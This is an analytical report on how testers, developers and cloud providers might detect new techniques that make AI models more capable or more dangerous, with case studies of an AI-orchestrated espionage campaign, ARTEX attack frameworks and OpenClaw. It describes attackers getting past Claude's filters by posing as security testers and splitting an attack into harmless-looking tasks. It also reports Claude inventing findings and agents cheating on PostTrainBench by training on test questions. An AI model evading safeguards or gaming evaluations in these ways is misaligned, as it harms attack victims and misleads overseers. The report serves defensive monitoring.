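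The cyber version's small gain on professional-level CTF challenges was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to expose. Web browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The model had also already received extensive training as an agent.

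They also tried fine-tuning on another model's successful runs and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additional methods added more than four percentage points. They extended the curve for repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but would risk discovery on a live system. In biology, taking the most common of many answers didn't help.

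OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached High capability in either field, after which OpenAI released it.

The study is strong evidence about fine-tuning, because few attackers could match OpenAI's methods or spending, although its training data covered only some of the relevant skills. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds, because Wallace and colleagues used only basic ones and acknowledged that other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several agents. A few months later, Poetiq got good results from the same model with a refinement loop, a technique OpenAI's testers hadn't tried.

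OpenAI also relied partly on a comparison with other open-weight models, some of which already scored about as well in biology. It hadn't fine-tuned those models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level of capability.

### Deciding when to stop

No test can show that a better technique doesn't exist. What testers report is, in effect, the highest score among the techniques they have tried:

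measured capability = max score(t), for every technique t in the set T.

Adding a technique to T can raise this number but never lower it. Testers can stop once one technique takes a model past a dangerous threshold, but if every technique they try falls short, an untested one might still take it past.

Developers nevertheless depend on such negative results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind can use dangerous capability evaluations to argue that a model needs no special protections because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may put in much more effort than the company's testers.

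A curve that has levelled off shows only that more compute no longer helps one model with one technique. With a different technique, performance could rise with compute again. McFadyen and colleagues say that weak gains in their experiments don't rule out larger ones with other scaffolds or tools.

METR's guidelines ask testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team should then try to find one. If the second team quickly finds a large improvement, the first stopped too early. A record of many such attempts would show how much testers usually miss and would be a better basis for a safety buffer than judgement alone. Two teams that read the same papers may still overlook the same idea.

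Testers can also give the model more help than an attacker is likely to have, such as a larger budget, expert hints or a perfect verifier. A model that fails even with this help is further from being dangerous than one that fails without it. Shah and colleagues recommend giving people who test safeguards a similar advantage over attackers, for example by telling them exactly how the safeguards work.

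A practical rule is to stop testing new techniques when a gain as large as any seen so far wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a developer adds protections when a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and no technique has ever added more than 25 points on similar tasks. A model whose best score is 15% would reach only 40% after another gain of that size, so testers can reasonably stop. A model that scores 45% could reach 70%, so the developer should add protections now.

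The rule's reliability depends heavily on the baseline. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt and 0.71 with Naptime, on a single attempt each. A tester who added 25 points to the first score would have greatly underestimated the second. The rule is more reliable when the baseline already includes good tools, room to reason and a budget at which the score has levelled off, but a new technique can still raise the score more than any earlier one did.

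## Evidence from products, usage records and attacks

If an attacker finds a technique that every tester has missed, the first sign of it will appear in requests to a model, in the use of rented computing power or on a victim's network. This evidence of use usually arrives later than a paper or public code repository would, but it can reveal techniques that their inventors never meant to publish.

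Most misuse involves no new technique. Signs of an unfamiliar enhancement would include a model completing tasks it failed in its developer's tests, or unrelated accounts suddenly sending requests in the same unusual pattern.

| Evidence | Who sees it | What would suggest a new enhancement | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a hosted model | The company that runs the model | Long chains of automatic steps, or success at tasks the model failed in tests | Doesn't cover rival services or private copies |
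| Published threat reports | Anyone | The same working method used by several unrelated groups | Appear weeks or months later and cover selected cases |
| Privately shared intelligence | The companies and authorities involved | Matching patterns on several services | Privacy law, contracts and commercial secrecy |
| Computing patterns at a cloud provider | The cloud provider | Heavy use of a model that doesn't fit the customer's business | An efficient technique causes no spike |

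### What a developer can see

When a model runs on its developer's servers, automated classifiers can screen the traffic and analysts can investigate suspicious accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

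They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. If an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produced a working exploit, the multiplied score would be zero because the user had no harmful intent, but the added score would still bring the case to an analyst's attention. This helps with early detection because a new technique may work before anyone has used it to cause harm.

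The usual signs of a dangerous attacker correlated only weakly with the risk score. The correlation was 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the score, and 0.27 between the number of techniques and the score. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to its scaffold, which linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation.

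ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of orchestration. All 13,873 actions fit existing categories, so an analyst who only counted known techniques would have missed the enhancement. Anthropic is now developing signals for long autonomous sequences, changes of direction the model chooses during an attack, and the use of outside tools.

The case for watching scaffolds depends heavily on this one group, though. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with records detailed enough to classify, so the sample may not represent misuse in general. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain part of the rise, and Anthropic also released stronger models during that year. Tracking a single model version over time would be more informative. If people began achieving more with an unchanged model, that would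 be the same kind of clue as a leaderboard jump without a new model.

Even the owner of an account may be the wrong person to investigate. In a 2026 case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

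The group's scaffold divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results over several days. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked harmless on its own, so a filter that judged one request at a time was unlikely to recognise the attack. Anthropic detected the activity only after it had continued for some time.

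Two patterns in the records pointed to automation. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than any person could type. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files instead of explaining things to a person. Neither pattern is suspicious by itself, because an ordinary coding agent can also work quickly and read large files.

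Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the times were two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and so do the longer ones, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the working time. But these figures don't include the work of building the scaffold, and a few minutes of expert judgement may matter more than hours of scanning.

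The people also had to check Claude's results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that defenders can search for in their own records. Others doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, or thought that a few successes with well-known hacking tools were unimpressive.

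The first objection is the most serious, because only Anthropic held the full records and outsiders couldn't check its account. The 80% to 90% figure is also an inference from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and Anthropic didn't publish the calculation. The company had some interest in a dramatic story, since its report recommends using AI for defence and Anthropic sells AI. But it also disclosed its model's failures. The account is good evidence that a scaffold could automate much of a real attack, but weaker evidence for the exact share of the work the model did.

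The use of well-known tools matters less than the critics suggested. The group mostly connected open-source security programs to Claude through a public standard, and focused its own development on combining them. This makes the scaffold easier to copy than one that depends on secret software.

The report gives no date for the campaign's start, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group worked before Anthropic noticed. Other developers and defenders had to wait about two months after detection for a public account.

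### The British warning of November 2026

The method spread within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds the method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common the method is. According to the report, free public frameworks now reproduce much of the 2025 scaffold.

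One such framework is ARTEX, an open-source program that lets language models carry out security tests with little human direction. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it was released in July 2026 and was being misused by August, though *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August. The developer said the tool was for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

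On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about such frameworks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run against many targets. Security companies were also tracking the rise (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

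The NCSC also stressed that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them only capabilities they could already obtain. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The frameworks may still have mattered, because an enhancement can make each attack much cheaper without making new attacks possible. The same people can then attack many more targets. Analysts who looked only for unprecedented attacks would miss this, so they also need to track the cost and human time behind each successful attack, just as testers can measure the cost per success.

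The British warning is better evidence than the espionage case that a technique has spread. It is less useful for judging what the technique adds, because cheap models were improving while the frameworks spread and it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise in attacks. Testers could measure a new framework's contribution by running an older open model with and without it. Most of the attacks were probably far less severe than the harms that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, although a tool that cheaply compromises many organisations could eventually cause damage on that scale.

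The signal also came late. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated the rise in attacks to that month.

### Partial records and privacy

Even companies that have records struggle to interpret them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, catalogues the main difficulties that practitioners and researchers described. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 experts from universities and industry. It does not measure how common the problems are or test solutions.

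One difficulty is that analysts have no agreed baselines or thresholds. An analyst can't recognise an unusual jump in performance without knowing what is normal for that model and that kind of user. Workshop participants also said it was often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

Usage records rarely show what a user intends. Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations, can't definitively determine the purpose of a request. A security tester and a criminal may request the same network scan, and either may have built a new scaffold. This uncertainty matters less for early identification than for enforcement, because a legitimate tester's scaffold can also reveal what a model can now do. Analysts could therefore pass a scaffold to an evaluation team without first deciding whether its builder is malicious.

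Rao and colleagues also describe how the information is divided among companies. A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company monitors the use and reports back. Logs may also be scattered across many systems. The developer might see a series of short questions, while the product's owner sees that they belong to one long automated operation.

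Combining these records would help, but customers' privacy rights limit what companies can share. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing too. Removing names doesn't always make users anonymous, because the times and details of their activity can identify them. Aggregating the logs further protects users better but hides the sequence of steps that would reveal a scaffold.

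Companies also have little incentive to disclose incidents. The workshop participants pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and according to the literature, no central body collects reports of serious flaws.

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators and findings with authorities and industry partners. For identifying enhancements, the most useful thing to share would be a description of how the method divides up work, what tools it connects and how much human help it needs. Another company could search its own records for the same pattern, and the description needn't include a customer's messages. It has to be detailed enough for that search without becoming a set of instructions, which is a good reason to share it privately first.

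### Models beyond the developer's view

Hosted services cover a shrinking share of the problem. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that open-weight models were approaching the cyber capabilities of models from the leading American companies. It also reported that underground markets were selling custom models, as well as commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

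ARTEX works with both commercial and open models. Analysts examined copies that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. An attacker who uses an open-weight model through a hosting service still leaves records that the hosting company could monitor, but one who runs a private copy of the model leaves no records with any AI company.

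Better monitoring by one developer can therefore distort the evidence. Skilled attackers have the most reason to leave, so the accounts the developer catches may increasingly belong to careless or inexperienced people. A fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers have given up or that they have moved to another model.

After a private attack, the remaining evidence is on the victim's network. The NCSC found that current frameworks were noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier. The FBI added that the noise may not help much, because some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours.

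Defenders also can't tell from a noisy attack which model or scaffold produced it. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, explains that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that defenders collect. In one unusual case, Sophos could examine a device that still held the attackers' development framework. Sophos therefore thinks that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove.

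A recovered framework is far more useful than a count of incidents because testers can measure what it adds to a model's capabilities. Counts such as the 1,600 exposed ARTEX panels show how widely a tool has spread, but such counts are possible only once someone knows what to search for.

### Monitoring at cloud providers

Large models need specialised chips, which many people rent from cloud providers. Goemans and colleagues consider three ways these providers could look for misuse that AI developers can't see.

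A provider could verify its customers' identities and the purpose of their work, as banks do. This might help it distinguish a security company from a suspicious new customer, but critics have argued that such checks conflict with privacy rules. The checks would also fail to catch someone using a stolen account.

A provider could instead monitor content. If it hosts the model itself, an automated system could keep and inspect logs only when a highly precise filter indicates misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. Monitoring is much harder when customers rent bare hardware and run their own models, and may require advances in confidential computing, which protects data from the cloud provider even during processing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with such methods.

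The least intrusive option is to look for unusual patterns of computation without reading any content. A customer who suddenly uses a lot of inference compute might be searching software for vulnerabilities with a technique that depends on many attempts. But much legitimate work also needs heavy inference, and harmful use may not stand out.

Many enhancements would cause no visible spike. Wei and colleagues, for example, improved their hacking agent with only a few dollars' worth of computing. A technique that gets better results from fewer tokens could even reduce a customer's computing use. These patterns are therefore better for finding people who use brute force than for finding clever new scaffolds.

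Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. Suppose, for example, that 10 of a provider's 100,000 customers are misusing models. A content filter catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 1,000 customers, so only one flagged customer in 126 is a misuser. Then suppose that the provider inspects a flagged customer's logs only if their computing use also looks unusual, which is true of 60% of the misusers and 5% of the others. If the two signals are independent, about 5 misusers and 50 innocent customers remain, so roughly one inspection in 11 finds a misuser.

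Filtering this precisely misses half of the misusers. The signals also won't be independent for security companies, which legitimately discuss exploits and use a lot of compute. Both filters could flag hundreds of these companies, and the provider would need identity checks to rule them out.

Lawyers and engineers haven't yet studied in depth whether any of this is feasible. Providers would have to coordinate, or attackers could move to one that doesn't monitor. The cost of screening content would fall on every customer. On present evidence, the strongest case is for narrow monitoring of models that a cloud provider hosts itself, with a precise trigger required before anyone reads a log. Inspecting all rented hardware would intrude on far more people and still miss a small open-weight model on an attacker's own computer.

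## Why warnings often come too late

Criminals were already using AI attack frameworks when the British warning about them appeared in November 2026. Whether a warning arrives in time depends on how fast a technique spreads and how fast people can respond.

### The condition for a useful warning

The warning time for a technique runs from the first usable sign of it to its wide adoption. A warning is useful only if

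warning time > time to notice + time to test + time to act.

Suppose a monitor takes two weeks to notice a technique, testers take four weeks to try it on existing models, and a developer takes six weeks to add safeguards. The warning time then has to be longer than 12 weeks. Four weeks is plausible for testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, with a four-week window, of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot addressed a much broader question than whether one scaffold works, so a single retest could be quicker. The two-week and six-week figures are only illustrative.

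A warning that meets the condition can still come too late, because a skilled attacker may use a technique long before most people do. Responding also takes longer for an open-weight model, because defenders have to do it, and they may need months to patch their software.

The table applies the condition to three well-known enhancements. Wide adoption has no exact date, so the dates in that column are judgements about when many unrelated people had started using the technique.

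| Technique | Suitable model | First sign | First version others could reproduce | Wide adoption | Weeks from first sign | Weeks from reproducible version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | GPT-3, June 2020 | February 2021 | January 2022 | about May 2022 | about 65 | about 17 |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | GPT-4o, May 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 | late January 2025 | about 20 | about 1 |
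| OpenClaw | Commercial models of November 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 | late January 2026 | about 9 | about 9 |

A team that needed 12 weeks would have had enough time for step-by-step prompting, but for trained reasoning only if it had started at the first sign. Even then, it would have been too late for OpenClaw. The warning times get shorter down the table, but three famous successes are too few to establish a trend.

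### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 in June 2020. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which suggested telling a model to solve a problem by splitting it into steps. That November, Nye and colleagues reported in *Show Your Work* that models did better at adding long numbers and predicting a program's output when they wrote out their intermediate work.

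In January 2022, a Google team led by Jason Wei published the paper that made the method famous, with measurements on several large models. By May, Kojima and colleagues had found that the worked examples weren't necessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score of one version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on harder school maths.

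In February 2021, a monitor could have known that the idea existed and that trying it would cost almost nothing, but not that it mattered. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have found out whether it did by running a few hundred problems with and without the extra instruction. By November 2021, the monitor would have had measurements from a closely related method, and many more people could try the idea because OpenAI had removed the waiting list for GPT-3. The January paper then showed that the idea mattered.

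Inattention only partly explains the delay. Kojima and colleagues got their large gains from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The original model gained much less, so a test in 2020 would probably have found a real but unimpressive effect.

### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that scores rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. On a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, o1 scored 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

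A monitor could therefore have known in September that a very large gain was possible after pre-training, and roughly what kind of training had produced it. But it couldn't have tried the method on an open-weight model, because OpenAI had kept the details secret. A second sign came on 20 November, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, which suggests that the method had stayed secret for ten weeks at most.

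On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its parameters and a description of its training. To make a variant called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from a base model and rewarded it only for correct answers and correct formatting. This training raised its score on a maths exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said that training R1 cost $294,000, not including the base model. Within a week of the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for less than $30. The Berkeley project, TinyZero, taught a small model to reason only about number puzzles, so it reproduced the method but not R1's abilities.

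Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* suggests that the copies were so cheap because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that the base model already picked up in pre-training. Earlier researchers had tried to teach models maths with as many as 14.3 million worked examples. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems did far better, because the model could try different approaches and keep the ones that worked. If this explanation is right, the base model is the expensive part, and anyone who already has one needs little more than the post-training method. Interconnects acknowledges the counterargument that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is new.

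A team that waited for DeepSeek's paper before starting its tests would have had about a week, but one that started in September could have used the intervening months to test o1 for dangerous capabilities. Because OpenAI still controlled o1, the results would have been a forecast of what an open version might do once somebody else worked out the method.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that connects a language model to a person's computer and lets them give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger wrote it as a weekend project and published it in November 2025. It drew modest attention for two months, according to *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify AI agents. Then a post on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, brought it a wide audience in late January, as *Agents Unleashed* recounts.

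On 30 January, Steinberger announced that the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow, and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week (quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)*, 2026). By May it had more than 360,000 stars and was the sixth most-starred project on the site, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

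*ASTELD* dates the take-off to 29 January, the day the project took its present name, and gives a rate of 17,084 stars a day. That date must be too late, because one day at that rate would account for only about a sixth of the stars that Steinberger reported on the 30th. More than 80,000 people had probably starred the project before the renaming, so a monitor that reacted to news of the new name would have missed most of the initial surge in stars.

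Stars measure only attention, but *Agents Unleashed* also reports millions of installations within days. Hobbyists bought up Mac Mini computers to run their agents on separate machines. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) found the adoption remarkable because the software was still awkward to set up.

Activity in the project's code was an earlier sign than its popularity. Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026) counted 2,151 commits, or recorded changes to the code, in the project's public history for December 2025, about 69 a day, when few people had heard of it. This sign is weaker than it looks, because AI tools have made commits easier to produce. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that GitHub Copilot's agent alone had made more than 1.1 million commits in 85,739 projects by the autumn of 2025.

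Even someone monitoring AI agents who picked out OpenClaw in December might have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the first version had no plug-ins or marketplace. A redesign in late January added "skills", files of instructions for particular jobs, and a public registry called ClawHub where people could share them. The agent could now extend itself by installing a skill or changing its own code. A test of the December version would have measured a much more limited program, and there were only days of warning before the redesigned version spread.

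The registry also grew faster than anyone could review it. Xiong and Zhang estimate that it held 33,399 skills in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. People had created 63% of the June listings in March and April. Growth then slowed sharply, and commits to OpenClaw itself fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. A three-month review would have finished only as the boom was ending.

The data that monitors rely on can add to the delay. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* searched an archive of public code that its maintainers update in occasional snapshots. The December 2024 snapshot contained no trace of the coding agents that spread in 2025, while the October 2025 snapshot contained over a million of their commits. Someone who relied on those two snapshots could have learned of the change ten months late. Public sources can also disappear. ClawHub withdrew its public version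 history and the text of users' comments while Xiong and Zhang were studying them.

### Secrecy in the laboratories

OpenAI announced o1, but laboratories also use many techniques that they never announce. The best evidence of how much they keep private comes from an outside review of Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at METR worked on the question for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

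METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching these conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, where a monitor would look for signs of a new enhancement. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out.

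The missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The doubling also includes progress from every source, including better pre-training, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had found any particular enhancement.

Outsiders who rely on public models see slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

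Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing a method that makes models more capable would help rivals, and eventually attackers, use it. Secrecy therefore delays wide adoption of a method as well as the first sign of it, and if the method stayed secret forever, outsiders would have little need of a warning. But such a secret may not last long, as happened with o1. When a rival rediscovers and publishes the method, testers outside the original company are unprepared, and everyone else can start using it the same day.

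### Techniques that need a stronger model

Some techniques are public for years before they become useful. Davidson and colleagues observed that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough. The Google team found that step-by-step prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and sometimes scored worse than they did without it. TinyZero showed a similar pattern at a much smaller scale. A model with half a billion parameters only guessed at the puzzles, while one with 1.5 billion learned to check its answers and try again.

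Warnings often come late because the usual signs, such as a new paper or code release, can appear long before a technique becomes dangerous. Suppose researchers publish a scaffold for finding software flaws in January, and testers find that it adds nothing to any existing model. In October, a developer releases a stronger model, and the same scaffold works on it immediately. Monitoring for new techniques produces no alert in October because no new paper or code appears. Although the paper came out nine months earlier, the first evidence of danger leaves no warning time.

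However, a careful monitor has an unusual advantage in these cases because it knows the technique long before the danger begins. It can prepare a test and run it on the day the stronger model comes out. If the technique's benefit has grown steadily with model size, the monitor may even be able to anticipate the danger with the kind of forecast Ruan and colleagues made.

Stronger base models may also shorten the time between enhancements. Interconnects argues that larger base models can absorb a wider range of changes, which would let post-training progress faster. Its author's team revised the post-training of a small open model and raised its average score from 35 to 48, while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. If larger models offer more room for such gains, each major release could make several shelved techniques worth retesting at once.

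### Harmless parts in combination

Testers usually examine one technique at a time, but people who use enhancements combine them. AlphaCode, the programming system in the 2023 survey, shows how misleading the separate results can be. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues collected the share of problems solved after each addition:

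| Techniques added so far | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| One | 6.6% |
| Two | 7.7% |
| Three | 6.8% |
| Four | 10.6% |
| Five | 12.4% |
| All six | 12.2% |

A tester who stopped after the third technique would have reported that the first three had almost no effect. With all six, the model solved nearly twice as many problems as it had with none. A model less than a third of the size, given the same six techniques, solved 7.5%, more than the larger model solved without them.

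The table doesn't prove that the early techniques contributed to the later gains, because the fourth and fifth might have worked just as well without them. To find out, AlphaCode's developers would have had to test other combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly as techniques are added. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Monitors can't test them all on every model, so they have to guess which ones attackers are likely to try.

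The maths model Minerva provides clearer evidence. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone improved its performance on a set of university-level science problems as much as a 67-fold increase in training compute would have. When Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimate rose to 2,400-fold. A monitor would hardly think of such a simple second step as dangerous. Both figures come from fitted lines, so the size of the increase is much less certain than its direction.

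OpenClaw combined familiar parts too. Frameworks for building AI agents, such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph, already existed, but their users had to write code and understand how the pieces fitted together. UNU's *the lobster in the machine* argues that OpenClaw's contribution was to make agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. That somewhat overstates how accessible it was, since installing it took some trouble. But a test of the models' raw ability could have missed the change, because they could already do most of these tasks and OpenClaw increased the number of people who could get them to.

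ClawHub's 65,175 skills could form more than 2 billion pairs, and reviewers struggled even with single skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, although 85% of those with readable text mentioned powerful actions such as running commands, reaching the internet or using passwords.

Three automated scanners covered nearly all the skills and disagreed about 38% of them. Two security specialists then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed a closer look. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills with complete records, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. The scanners also looked only for security problems, and ClawHub has no scanner for skills that make an agent dangerously capable. Judging capability would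 probably be harder, because it depends on the model and on whatever else the user has installed.

### AI systems that search for enhancements

People developed all the techniques described so far, and people tend to publish papers, post code or at least talk about their work. But an AI system can search for enhancements privately and continuously. Wei and colleagues had a small open model rewrite its own hacking scaffold, and more ambitious experiments have used stronger models.

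*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The system picks an agent from a collection, asks it to propose a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work join the collection and can become the starting point for later ones. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a set of real software bugs and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them.

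The starting agent was deliberately simple, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Anthropic had already reported 49% for the same model on the full set of bugs, using a plain scaffold its engineers wrote by hand. The search therefore roughly caught up with good human work. For early warning, the speed of the search matters more than the size of the improvement. One run took about two weeks, and somebody running it privately would have produced no paper, repository or leaderboard entry. The run was also shorter than the four weeks testers might need to evaluate the result.

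*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do the training themselves. Each agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost less than $45 at the rate Wei and colleagues paid. The agent decides what data to collect and how to train the model. The best agent reached an average score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-trained versions of the same models.

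The agents did much better on some narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling outside software tools correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Someone who wants one harmful skill needs only a narrow success, so the agents' average score understates the concern. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. An automated search will find ways to raise the score without improving the model's ability, so its discoveries need as much checking as a human inventor's.

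Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best. More recently, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it called the guess substantially uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

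Testers can examine the version of OpenClaw that people download, but not every version it turns into, because each agent can install skills and modify its own code. Two copies that started out identical may soon have different abilities. *Agents Unleashed* mentions a user who told an OpenClaw agent to build further agents to work under it.

### Outside review of training runs

If laboratories keep their methods secret, one remedy is to let independent reviewers inspect the work confidentially. Reviewers could test unfinished versions of a model, examine the training data and the reward system, or read a record of what the developer changed and why. Testing unfinished versions is the least intrusive option, because reviewers don't have to learn how the developer trained the model. It could still reveal a sudden rise in a dangerous skill months before the public sees the model. Reviewers can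 also run the tests while training continues, so they needn't delay a release.

Companies have already accepted some outside review. In METR's pilot of early 2026, all four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Outside review therefore doesn't always end in secrecy, although Anthropic made heavier redactions in a later study. That study examined how the company makes progress, which is what a rival would most like to know.

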